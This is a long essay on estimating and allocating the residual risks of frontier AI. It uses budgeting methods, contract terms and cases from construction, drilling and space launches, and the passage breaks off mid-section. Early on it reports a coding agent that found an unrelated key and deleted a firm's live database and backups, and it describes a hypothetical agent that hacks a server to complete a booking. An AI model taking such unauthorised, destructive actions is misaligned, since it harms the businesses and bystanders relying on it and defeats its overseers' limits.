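# Pricing and sharing the residual risks of frontier AI between developers and customers

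## What is residual risk, and who can end up bearing it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a party has put its chosen safeguards in place. In frontier AI, the business of training and selling the most capable general-purpose models, it includes computing capacity that a company must pay for but cannot use, faulty answers, harmful actions by software agents, and rare accidents that could cost more than any company owns. Pricing such a risk means estimating its average cost, and sharing it means deciding, preferably beforehand, who will pay for a loss. Builders, offshore drillers, rocket launch companies and nuclear operators routinely do both. The practice is much newer between AI developers, which train models and sell access to them, and their customers, the businesses that buy access and use the models in their own work or products.

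In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and customer records of car rental firms. Cursor supplied the agent, a program that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, the agent hit a credential error, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live database, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and the nine-second deletion also erased the backups stored with it.

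All three companies had taken precautions. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that his firm had paid for the most expensive model available and put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Cursor's own standing instructions told the agent to avoid destructive commands. Railway held deletions for 48 hours if a person made them in its dashboard, but Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway admitted in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an older route through its programming interface carried them out at once. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the key. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, and that nothing had warned him how much power this one had. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the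 right choice obvious.

The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and harm to both the company and its clients. Railway later recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware reported, extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. By then Crane had contacted lawyers. He blamed Cursor and Railway, but left for later the question of how to divide responsibility between the model and the firms that had connected it to live systems.

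### What remains after the safeguards

A company can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that creates it. PocketOS, for example, could have kept agents off every machine that held a key to live data. A company can also reduce the risk, for instance by using a key with fewer permissions or keeping a copy of the database at a second provider. Or it can transfer the risk by getting another firm or an insurer to promise to pay. Unlike avoidance and reduction, which lower the total risk, a transfer mostly changes who bears it. The company still loses if the other party cannot pay or disputes the bill.

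Residual risk can be avoidable. It is the risk that remains after the safeguards a party has chosen, and a party may choose few or choose in ignorance, as Crane did when he stored a key without knowing what it could access. The size of a party's residual risk also depends on what others do. When Railway changed its deletion rule, it lowered the residual risk of every business that kept a database there, without those businesses having to do anything.

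The usual measure is the expected loss: the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over all the losses considered. If the possible losses are L₁, L₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

In an invented example, a customer runs one agent and each year faces a 20% chance of an error that costs $50,000 to fix, a 1% chance of one that costs $2 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that costs $3 billion. These contribute $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 to an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Half of that comes from an event the customer will almost certainly never see. If the customer sets aside $60,000 a year, it can pay for the $50,000 error and might survive the $2 million one, but the $3 billion one would bankrupt it even though it had set aside its full expected loss.

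That last part of the sum is tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its planned share offering, said a catastrophic incident involving its models might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that managers tend to put such losses out of mind because they are so extreme, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make companies guard against them.

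### The chain of parties

There may be half a dozen firms between the chip factory and the person harmed by a model's mistake. Insurers and the state can also bear some of the risk.

| Party | Part it plays | How a loss can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Make the processors and run the data centres | A developer runs short of money and defaults on its commitments |
| Developer | Trains the model and sells access to it | A training run fails, capacity stands idle, or someone sues over what the model did |
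| Reseller | Builds the model into a product or platform and sells that on | Its buyers hold it responsible for the product's errors |
| Customer | Uses the model in its own work or products | It repairs the damage and answers to its own clients |
| End user | Gives the instructions or relies on the answers | It loses money or data, often under standard terms it could not negotiate |
| Third party | Has no contract with the developer or the customer | It suffers the harm and must find someone to claim from |
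| Insurer | Accepts stated losses in return for a premium | It pays claims, perhaps many at once if one fault strikes many policyholders |
| The state | Sets the rules and responds to emergencies | It pays, or leaves victims unpaid, when nobody else can |

Real cases fit the table loosely. Cursor was in the reseller's position and PocketOS in the customer's, but Railway supplied its cloud service to PocketOS, not to Anthropic, so it was on a side branch of the chain. According to Crane's account, the rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and with nobody further up the chain. The drivers at the counter dealt only with the rental firms, so any who lost money were third parties in the full sense.

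Control over the risk is split among the firms in the same chain. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group of lawyers and technology companies observed that the developer has the most power over a model's basic behaviour but limited knowledge of where it will be used. Firms nearer the point of use know the task better but are less able to change the model. The National Law Review's *"Rogue" AI Agents* adds that a customer's own settings can be the weak point even if nobody has breached the underlying platform. This makes it hard to apply the rule that whoever controls a risk should carry it. In the PocketOS case, for example, at least three firms could each have prevented the loss alone.

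### A party's own losses, and claims by others

A party can suffer a loss directly or face a claim from someone else who has suffered one. PocketOS directly lost working days, and would have lost three months of records if Railway had not recovered them. The same event can lead to both kinds of loss. A missing booking is the rental firm's own loss, and it becomes a claim once the firm bills PocketOS for it. A party bears its direct losses without anyone having to prove fault in court, whereas a claim costs it nothing until someone brings it, and may fail for lack of evidence even when the harm is clear.

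Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an American electronics company where an employee used AI to set and post prices. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the AI posted a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 people ordered it. A seller in that position can choose to honour the price and take the loss itself, or to cancel the orders and wait for complaints.

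Developers face far larger losses of their own, many of them before there is any product. These early losses come from training risks, such as chips arriving late, a run failing, or the finished model being worse than planned. Because no customer has yet used the model, the developer and its lenders and investors bear the cost. Computing contracts add to these risks. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes a two-sided bet on timing. If capacity arrives late, Anthropic cannot serve the demand it has, and if demand comes late, the company pays for idle machines, since it owes most of the money either way. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that revenue rises and falls with use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed.

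Deployment risks begin when people use the model. They include wrong answers and harmful actions by agents, and the losses spread to customers and others. Training and deployment risks overlap. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". The developer would have to pay for computing again, and customers who had built products on the withdrawn model would have to rebuild them.

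### Four ways of assigning a loss

By default, whoever suffers a loss bears it, and this can be true even after a serious accident. The Singapore group worked through an invented case in which a woman tells a personal assistant agent to book a class that opens at midnight. The server with her details is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into it, disrupting the cloud provider's service and exposing strangers' documents. Some of those strangers then fall victim to identity theft. The woman had told the agent to ask before any high-impact step, and the cloud provider had industry-standard security. The group accepted that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care, in which case a claim based on fault could fail and the strangers would bear their own losses. Some members objected that agents are known to behave unpredictably, so the people who build and use them might be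 taken to have accepted the risk.

A contract can move the loss to another party, mainly through four kinds of term. A warranty is a promise that a product or service will meet a stated standard. A disclaimer is a statement that a party does not accept responsibility for a stated kind of loss. An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay certain losses or legal claims that fall on another. A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other. The terms interact. If a developer indemnifies a customer up to a cap of $1 million, and a court orders the customer to pay $5 million (invented figures again), the customer must still pay $4 million. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) points out that an indemnity also does not prevent the lawsuit or bind the customer's clients or regulator. Current terms often leave the customer with more of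 the loss than executives suppose. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large provider makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A court can also assign the loss, even between parties who never agreed on anything. Contract law enforces duties that the parties have chosen, and ordinarily only those parties can rely on them. Tort law imposes duties whether or not anyone agreed to them, above all the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline refused the refund and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. The tribunal held the airline liable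 for negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains.

Commentators disagree about how far contracts can settle who bears these risks. Hyperdimensional favours contracts for foreseeable harms between firms that deal with each other, and would even shield developers from tort claims if they joined such a system and its contracts provided for injured outsiders. A reader objected that this misses the central question, which concerns a developer at fault and a stranger who has no contract with it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, agree with the reader on this point. They would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to divide liability among themselves, except for harm to third parties. The exception seems right, because even if two firms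 promise to compensate bystanders, the bystanders have no say in the amount.

Finally, an insurer may be willing to accept the loss in return for a premium. Insurance and indemnities both create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. If Anthropic or Cursor had promised to cover PocketOS's losses, PocketOS would have had less reason to check what its stored keys could do. Moral hazard also affects a developer that disclaims all liability, because the developer then gains little from making its model more careful, except in reputation and sales.

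Several of these mechanisms may apply to the same loss, one after another. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* distinguishes whom a victim can sue from who controlled the conduct and who agreed to pay. For example, a rejected job applicant might successfully sue the supplier of a screening tool, but the employer might end up paying because it agreed to indemnify the supplier when it bought the tool.

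### Why a price matters

Somebody still bears a risk that has no price, usually whoever failed to notice it. The rental firms, Crane wrote, did not know this kind of failure was possible, so they could not bargain over it or keep paper copies of Saturday's bookings. Confusion inside companies about who is responsible has the same effect, because a manager who believes another department bears the cost has no reason to budget for it. Entrepreneur reports that when Wharton School researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious AI mistake, about a quarter each named the employee using the tool, that employee's manager, and the risk team. Around 10% named the vendor.

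Even a rough estimate of expected loss helps the parties decide which safeguards are worth buying and who should bear the remaining risk. In an invented example, an agent's access to live data carries an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and a delay on deletions would cut this to $2,000 at a cost of $3,000. A customer with that estimate would buy the delay. It could then enter the remaining $2,000 in its risk register, the list of possible losses that large projects keep, or ask what the developer would charge to bear it. The charge should vary by use. Hyperdimensional predicts that a developer would offer a florist far more generous terms than a hospital.

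Weil and Arnold compare legal liability to a price on carbon, because both make a company pay in proportion to the harm it causes. They think nobody can measure AI risk well enough in advance to tax it, so they would have the courts charge for the harm afterwards. A developer that expects this charge must still guess its size when deciding how much to spend on safeguards and what to ask of its customers.

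## How do large projects turn a list of risks into a budget?

Engineers who plan roads, tunnels and particle detectors also have to estimate losses that may never happen. They list the risks in a risk register, assign each a probability and a cost, decide how to respond, and simulate the whole list to see how much money the project might need. A guidebook on highway costs from the US National Academies adds that a contract should make someone responsible for each risk, and that the risks should be reviewed regularly because old ones lapse and new ones appear during the work.

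### Writing the register

A useful entry in the risk list separates cause, event and effect. "Transformer delay", for example, is more useful written as "Because one factory makes all the transformers (cause), delivery may slip by six months (event), so the finished building would stand idle while the contractor charges for waiting (effect)." With the cause written down, the team can look for a safeguard that addresses it, such as a second supplier, and identify other risks that the same cause would trigger at the same time.

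Each entry also needs an owner and a response, which may be to avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. The probability and cost should then describe the residual risk. The cost of the response belongs in the ordinary budget, since the project will certainly incur it.

The wording of a risk register can decide whether a project can use its contingency money later. Gustaaf Brooijmans covered this in 2019 slides for the American team upgrading ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The US National Science Foundation, which was paying for part of the work, let the team spend contingency only on problems it had identified beforehand, and the team could not add a risk to the register after the event. If it needed another round of prototypes and had not listed that possibility, it had to do without them or find the money elsewhere, for instance by giving up other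 planned work. Brooijmans therefore advised colleagues to list the extra round without guessing its cause, but to make the entry specific enough to be credible and have a definite response.

The numbers mostly come from judgement. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023), written mainly for road and rail projects seeking federal money, says that relevant past data are rarely available and that people's guesses stay too close to the first figure they hear. It recommends a workshop of five to twelve people, some of them from outside the project. The group describes a good and a bad outcome in words, then estimates P10 and P90 values rather than an absolute minimum and maximum, because most people have seen a one-in-ten outcome but almost nobody has seen the worst possible one.

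Many organisations instead score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and plot the scores on a coloured grid. Braxton, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Annie Oakleying the Risk Cube*, call the resulting arithmetic "garbage math". A score of 4 does not mean twice as much as a score of 2, so the product of two scores is not an amount of money. Percentage bands are better, but a single band can still cover very different probabilities. The lowest band in the ATLAS team's guidance ran from 0 to 10%. It would include both a 10% chance of losing $200 million and a 1% chance of losing $2 billion, each with an expected loss of $20 million. An estimator who used the band's midpoint of 5% for both would get $10 million for the first and $100 million for the second.

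### Simulating the total

A project with dozens of risks could end in a vast number of ways, so analysts use a computer to sample them, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. In each trial, the program draws a random number for every risk to decide whether it occurs, picks a cost from the estimated range for each one that does, and records the total. After thousands of trials, the analyst sorts the totals and plots the share of trials that each possible budget would have covered, which usually produces an S-shaped curve. P50 is the budget that would have covered 50% of the trials, and P80 is the budget that would have covered 80%.

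The Commonwealth of Australia considers 5,000 to 10,000 trials enough for most transport projects. With 10,000 trials, chance should distort the result by only about 1%. According to its guide, too few trials are almost never the reason an estimate turns out badly wrong. More often, someone entered ranges that were too narrow or missed a major risk.

An invented example shows what the curve adds to a list of expected losses. Suppose a project faces four independent risks: a 50% chance of losing $40 million, a 20% chance of losing $100 million, a 10% chance of losing $200 million and a 1% chance of losing $2 billion. Each has an expected loss of $20 million, for a total of $80 million. There are only 16 combinations, so every point on the curve can be calculated exactly. For example, the total loss stays at or below $40 million if none of the three larger losses happens, which has a probability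 of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 71%.

| Budget | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| $40 million | 71% |
| $80 million (the total expected loss) | 71% |
| $100 million | 80% |
| $140 million | 89% |
| $200 million | 93% |
| $240 million | 97% |
| $340 million | 99% |
| $2.34 billion | 100% |

P50 is therefore $40 million, P80 is $100 million and P90 is $200 million. A budget equal to the expected loss of $80 million is no more likely to be enough than a budget of $40 million, because no combination of these risks costs between $40 million and $100 million. When $80 million is too little, it falls short by $149 million on average, and it would cover only 4% of the $2 billion loss. Even a budget set at P80 leaves about $37 million of the expected loss uncovered, because much of that average comes from rare, large losses.

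The four risks have equal expected losses but need different reserves. A project that holds $40 million against the $40 million risk can pay for it in full, and has an even chance of needing to. Any reserve it could afford against the $2 billion risk would go unused 99 times in 100 and be far too small the other time. If the team deleted that risk from the register, the expected loss would drop by a quarter, to $60 million, but P80 would still be $100 million, so a manager who looked only at P80 could not tell whether the largest risk was on the list.

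According to the Australian guide, setting aside the expected loss works only when a project has many small or medium risks that are independent of one another, because the money left over from risks that do not happen covers the ones that do. For a single very large risk, the guide recommends a separate fund with an agreed trigger and controls on releasing the money. It excludes rare events such as earthquakes from the contingency, leaving the project to insure against them or accept them.

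The curve also helps a team choose its responses. Suppose that spending $5 million would cut the chance of the $100 million loss from 20% to 5%. The expected loss falls by $15 million, which already justifies the expense, but P80 falls from $100 million to $40 million. (It moves so far partly because the example has only four risks. With dozens of them the curve would be smoother.)

### Contingency and management reserve

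The contingency is the gap between the base estimate, which is the cost if everything goes to plan, and the budget at the chosen point on the curve. No formula determines that point. An owner with many projects may accept P50 on each, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. A company that would fail if its only project overran needs a higher percentile.

Many companies skip the curve and set aside the sum of the expected losses. *Project Risk Costs*, an article in the *Journal of Management in Engineering*, compared that sum with Monte Carlo results for thousands of randomly generated risk lists and for lists from 271 real projects. The sum was often too low, and the cost of the risks could be up to three times higher. For firms without the skills to run a simulation, the article offers a formula for enlarging the sum. Its statement that such a budget "will overrun 50% of the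 time" holds only when high and low outcomes balance. In the four-risk example, the budget fails in 29% of cases, but by a lot. The article shows that adding up expected losses is a poor way to turn a list into a budget. It doesn't show whether the lists were right, because the 271 projects supplied estimated probabilities and costs, not final bills.

Projects hold a management reserve for problems that nobody listed. Senior managers control it, and the project team needs their permission to spend it. Braxton and colleagues describe it as a kind of self-insurance. They quote a saying among programme managers, "Money Allocated Is Money Spent", which is a reason to give teams tight budgets and hold the remaining money in reserve. If the budgets are too tight, though, teams overspend early and lose time replanning. Terminology varies, and the National Academies' highway guidebook includes unrecognised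 costs in contingency as well.

Both sums should shrink as the design becomes more complete. The guidebook reproduces a scale from Washington State's transport department. On that scale, when less than 2% of the project is defined, the final cost can range from half the estimate to three times the estimate. By the final design, the range is from 5% below the estimate to 10% above it.

Two parties can also divide a contingency between them, but the confidence level for the whole project does not carry over to each share. In a worked example in the Australian guide, the contingency for a whole project at P90 is enough to fund each of its parts only to about P79. The whole project can still reach P90 because an underspend in one part can pay for an overspend in another. If an owner and a contractor each held P90 for their own share, they would together set aside more money than the project needs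 at P90, and neither could count on the other's surplus.

### Risks that happen together

That saving depends on the risks being at least partly independent. A shortage of skilled labour, for example, can raise the cost of the foundations, the wiring and the roof at once. Such positive correlation leaves the expected total unchanged but makes very low and very high totals more likely, because high costs in one place are less often offset by low costs in another.

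The mathematics is short. Take n costs, each with the same standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Then

variance of the total = nσ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten costs and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times what it would be if the costs were independent. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore understate the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, by 57%. The error in P80 is usually smaller. For a system of 100 cost elements, the Commonwealth of Australia cites an understatement of about 8% if the true correlation is 0.2 and about 15% if it is 0.6.

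When a project has a few large risks, a shared cause can raise P95 but lower P80. Suppose that a single hidden cause drives all four risks in the invented example, so that a rarer loss occurs only when all the more common ones do. The expected loss is still $80 million, but the chance of losing nothing rises from 36% to 50%, and the chance of losing $300 million or more rises from 3% to 10%. P95 rises from $240 million to $340 million, while P80 falls from $100 million to $40 million, so a team that budgeted at P80 would conclude that the project had become safer.

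Nobody can estimate all the correlations directly. A budget with 1,000 cost lines has 499,500 pairs, and according to the guide, people probably can't judge even one partial correlation reliably. The guide recommends building the model around the sources of uncertainty, such as labour productivity or the price of concrete, so that a change in one source changes every cost it affects. About twenty sources are normally enough. If that isn't possible, an analyst can run the model once with no correlation and once with complete correlation. In one example, for a project costing roughly $1 billion, the two runs differed by $124 million at P90.

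### What the lists leave out

A simulation can only combine risks that someone wrote down. The ATLAS team compared its risk register with what it had spent, and Brooijmans reported that many of the large draws on contingency matched neither a listed risk nor the listed uncertainties in the estimates. The slides give no counts or dollar amounts, so the share can't be worked out from them. The team then asked people to add risks of the form "more complex than expected", and the next full simulation came out at about the total the team thought right. In effect, the managers trusted their experience of earlier work over the list and adjusted the list until the two agreed.

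*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) provides a much larger check. It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its owners had budgeted, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their budgets because a minority went far over budget. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

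Above twice the budget, the overruns followed a power law, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than under the familiar bell curve. The density of projects at a cost ratio x fell in proportion to x to the power −2.3. It follows that, among projects that cost more than twice their budget,

share costing more than x times the budget = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

By this formula, about 41% of them would cost more than four times the budget, and about 5% more than twenty times. An exponent between 2 and 3 gives the distribution a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the standard deviation is a poor measure of the danger. When the researchers fitted the tail from higher starting points, the exponent fell below 2 for some of those between about 7 and 19 times the budget, which makes even the mean infinite.

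The obvious gaps in the data make the projects look more successful than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records may also run projects better. The sample also omits cancelled projects. Most of the projects were small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in the tail between small and large ones.

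They suspect that dependence between components is the cause. They simulated a system with 300 components, letting one component overrun and passing the overrun on to every component that relied on it. Over 5,000 runs, the totals also followed a power law, with an exponent of 2.5. The result makes their explanation plausible, but they did not test it on real projects. If it is right, a risk register that treats each component's overrun as a separate event will miss the worst outcomes, even if it lists every component.

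Other samples show the same pattern. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% among 1,471 IT projects, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had a tail so fat that the mean is infinite. It uses a tail parameter equal to the 2022 exponent minus one, so the earlier 2.3 becomes 1.3, and a value of 1 or below implies an infinite mean. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the paper's value for IT as 0.92 and adds that 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over budget, and that these overran by 453% on average. No real project can cost an infinite amount, since its owner will run out of money or cancel it, but an average from past projects is a poor guide because one new disaster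 can shift it a long way.

### Starting from finished projects

Reference-class forecasting is the main response to these failures. A forecaster sets aside the details of the new project and looks at how similar ones turned out. She chooses a group of comparable finished projects, divides each one's final cost by the estimate its owners approved, sorts the ratios, and multiplies the new project's estimate by the ratio at the chosen percentile. Suppose she has 50 finished projects and the fortieth-lowest ratio is 1.4. A new project estimated at $500 million then has a P80 of $700 million and needs a contingency of $200 million.

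The final costs of past projects include everything that went wrong, foreseen or not, including problems that set off other problems. The forecaster therefore does not need a complete list of risks or a table of their correlations. P80 also remains usable when the tail is too fat for a stable average, because it depends on the fortieth of the fifty projects, ranked by cost ratio, and not on how bad the fiftieth was. For the same reason, it gives little information about the fiftieth. Fifty projects are too few to support a P99, and the ratios do not include any loss that none of the projects suffered.

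Choosing the group is the hardest part. It may be too narrow to contain enough projects, or so broad that it mixes unlike ones, and new kinds of work, such as frontier training runs, have few finished predecessors. Managers also resist comparing their projects with others. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) suggest that planners' tendency to see their decisions as one of a kind leads to poor performance. Braxton and colleagues point out that projects still exceed estimates based on past projects' final costs, even though those costs should already include overruns.

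A reference class also gives a manager nothing to act on. A ratio of 1.4 does not identify the supplier who may be late, which is a good reason to keep the register as well. The Commonwealth of Australia accepts a hybrid method, in which the analyst uses past projects to estimate the effect of general weaknesses, such as poor early definition or biased estimating, and uses the simulation to add the risks specific to the project. The analyst has to keep the two apart, or the budget will count the same overrun twice.

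An imperfect reference class can still set a minimum estimate. Flyvbjerg (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, recalls a Swedish official who needed cost figures for dismantling nuclear power stations, work with almost no precedent. The official proposed using Flyvbjerg's data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, assuming the nuclear risk would be higher. Flyvbjerg had assumed that data from other projects would not help. With that floor, the industry could start paying into a fund, and the government could adjust the payments as it learned the actual cost.

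## How do other hazardous industries divide the risk that remains?

A project's owner can keep the whole contingency fund and pay for whatever goes wrong, or pay contractors and insurers to carry some of the risk. The usual rule in construction, which the National Academies repeat in their highway guidebook, is that a contract should give each risk to the party best able to manage it. A builder decides how many crews to send and how closely to supervise them, so the builder should pay if they work slowly. The owner chooses the site and can survey it before anyone bids, so the owner often keeps the risk of bad ground.

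Nobody on the project controls the price of copper or the chance of a flood. Such risks should go to whoever can bear them most cheaply, generally a party with large reserves or one, like an insurer, that holds many unrelated risks. That party will charge more than the expected loss because it must hold money for a bad outcome and wants a return on that money. The extra charge can be worth paying if the loss would hurt the owner much more than it would hurt the other party.

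### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

In a construction contract, much of the risk moves through the payment terms. Let T be the cost that the owner and the contractor agree on as a target, C the actual cost, and s the share of any overrun that the contractor bears. Leaving out the contractor's profit,

payment = T + (1 − s) × (C − T)

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor's share of any overrun, s, is 1, so the owner pays the target cost T whatever the work costs. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, s is 0, and the owner pays the actual cost C. Target-cost contracts set s between 0 and 1. If a job with a target of $500 million costs $600 million (invented figures), a fixed-price contractor loses $100 million, a reimbursed one loses nothing, and one with a half share loses $50 million.

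A fixed price gives the contractor a strong reason to save money, but the contractor may do so by cutting quality or by arguing that each new request falls outside the agreed work. A contractor reimbursed for its costs has little reason to save, so the owner must check its bills, but the owner can change the design without renegotiating the price. Fixed prices therefore suit finished designs. When a project is barely defined, its costs could vary widely, and a careful bidder whose price covered much of that range would probably lose the job to a careless one.

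A fixed price also transfers only as much risk as the contractor can pay for. Suppose a contractor agrees to carry the four invented risks from the budgeting example, which have a combined expected loss of $80 million, for an extra $100 million. If it has $300 million of its own to lose, it can pay up to $400 million. That is enough even if all three of the smaller losses happen, at a cost of $340 million. But if the $2 billion loss happens, total losses average $2.06 billion, and the owner must cover the remaining $1.66 billion. The $2 billion loss has a 1% probability, so the owner still carries an expected loss of $16.6 million, about a fifth of the $80 million it paid the contractor $100 million to take on.

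### Westinghouse at Vogtle

In 2008 Georgia Power and its co-owners hired Westinghouse and a construction partner to build two reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, largely at fixed prices. Westinghouse had designed the reactor, and at the end of 2015 it bought the construction partner, so it controlled most of what could make the work late or expensive. Under the rule of control, the fixed prices therefore put the risk on the right company.

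But nobody had finished a reactor of this design in the United States, and construction costs rose far beyond what Westinghouse could afford. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. American law lets a bankrupt company reject a contract it has not finished performing, so the owners could no longer hold Westinghouse to its price. They did have a guarantee from its parent company, Toshiba, which paid them $3.68 billion.

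The owners then took charge of the project. They hired Bechtel to finish construction under a contract that reimbursed its costs and added a fee, which left the owners with most of the risk of further overruns. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Households paid some of the extra cost through their electricity bills. Westinghouse was also building two reactors of the same design in South Carolina, but those reactors' owners abandoned them.

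The fixed price saved the Vogtle owners whatever Westinghouse had lost before the bankruptcy, and the guarantee gave them something more. But the protection they had bought was in practice limited. The contract price did not show the limit, which they could only have estimated from the accounts of Westinghouse and Toshiba.

### Offshore drilling: each side pays for its own

Several companies work side by side on a drilling rig, and a small contractor's mistake can destroy equipment worth many times its fee. If each firm were liable for the damage it caused, each would need to insure everyone else's property, and the firms would spend years in court arguing over fault. The industry instead uses "knock-for-knock" indemnities, under which each company pays for injuries to its own employees and damage to its own property, even when another company was at fault. Each firm then insures only people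 and equipment it knows.

Oil spills need a different rule because they harm people outside the contract. Predecessors of BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, signed the drilling contract for the *Deepwater Horizon* in 1998. It divided responsibility for pollution by where the pollution began. Transocean took responsibility for spills of fuel, lubricants and other substances in its control on or above the water's surface. BP took responsibility for other pollution from the operations, including oil from the well. Each promise applied regardless of who had been negligent (Environmental Law Reporter, 2011).

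Other terms did depend on fault. For example, BP bore the loss of a damaged hole, but if Transocean's negligence had caused the damage, BP could make it redrill the hole at 80% of its normal rate. That gave Transocean a modest financial incentive to drill carefully without making it liable for the full value of the well.

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and releasing millions of gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean asked BP to cover the pollution claims against it. BP agreed that its indemnity covered ordinary negligence but denied that it covered gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care. In January 2012, Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled in *In re: Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* that BP had to cover compensation claims by third parties even if Transocean had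 been grossly negligent. He did not decide whether it had been. The contract's general clause defining the indemnities expressly included gross negligence, and Barbier found nothing in the pollution clause that specifically narrowed that definition.

BP also argued that public policy forbids such a promise. Barbier distinguished an indemnity from a release, in which one party gives up its right to claim against the other. Gross negligence invalidates a release, because the injured party would otherwise go unpaid. An indemnity leaves a fisherman's right to compensation intact and only changes which company pays him.

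Barbier also thought the exchange of promises gave Transocean some reason to take care, because gross negligence could as easily have caused a spill for which Transocean was responsible, according to a passage quoted by Courthouse News. He seems to overstate this incentive. A rig carries far less fuel than a reservoir holds oil, so the two companies' promises were very unequal in size. The danger to its own crew and rig probably gave Transocean a stronger reason to be careful.

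The indemnity did not cover punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. According to the law firm Jones Walker, BP also did not have to pay what Transocean spent proving its right to the indemnity, or to fund Transocean's defence at that stage. Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs to Transocean* (2012) reported that BP estimated the civil fines at around $3.5 billion, and that the maximum could be over $20 billion. In 2013 Transocean agreed to pay $1 billion in civil penalties. Both companies could claim to have won. BP (2012) stressed that the court had rejected full indemnity, while analysts at the bank UBS considered Transocean's potential liability much smaller than before.

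Five days after the Transocean ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana applied the same reasoning to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. BP alleged that Halliburton had concealed the results of cement tests. The court agreed that fraud could void an indemnity, but left open whether a serious breach of contract or an act that materially increased the risk would also void it. A company that relies on another's indemnity therefore has good reason to disclose what it knows about the danger.

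### Space launches: a calculated loss and a conditional promise

A rocket can fall on people who have nothing to do with the launch. Two treaties, from 1967 and 1972, make the country that conducts a launch liable for damage the launch causes to another country (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, 2025). So the US government already bore some of the risk when Congress designed a scheme for sharing it in 1988.

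The scheme starts with a number. For each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, the largest loss that it can reasonably expect. The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility*, define "reasonably expected" by a probability of at least 1 in 10 million for losses to third parties, and 1 in 100,000 for losses to government property and personnel. If M is the maximum probable loss for third parties, then roughly

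probability that third-party losses exceed M = 1 in 10,000,000

A project manager would call M the P99.99999 of a single launch.

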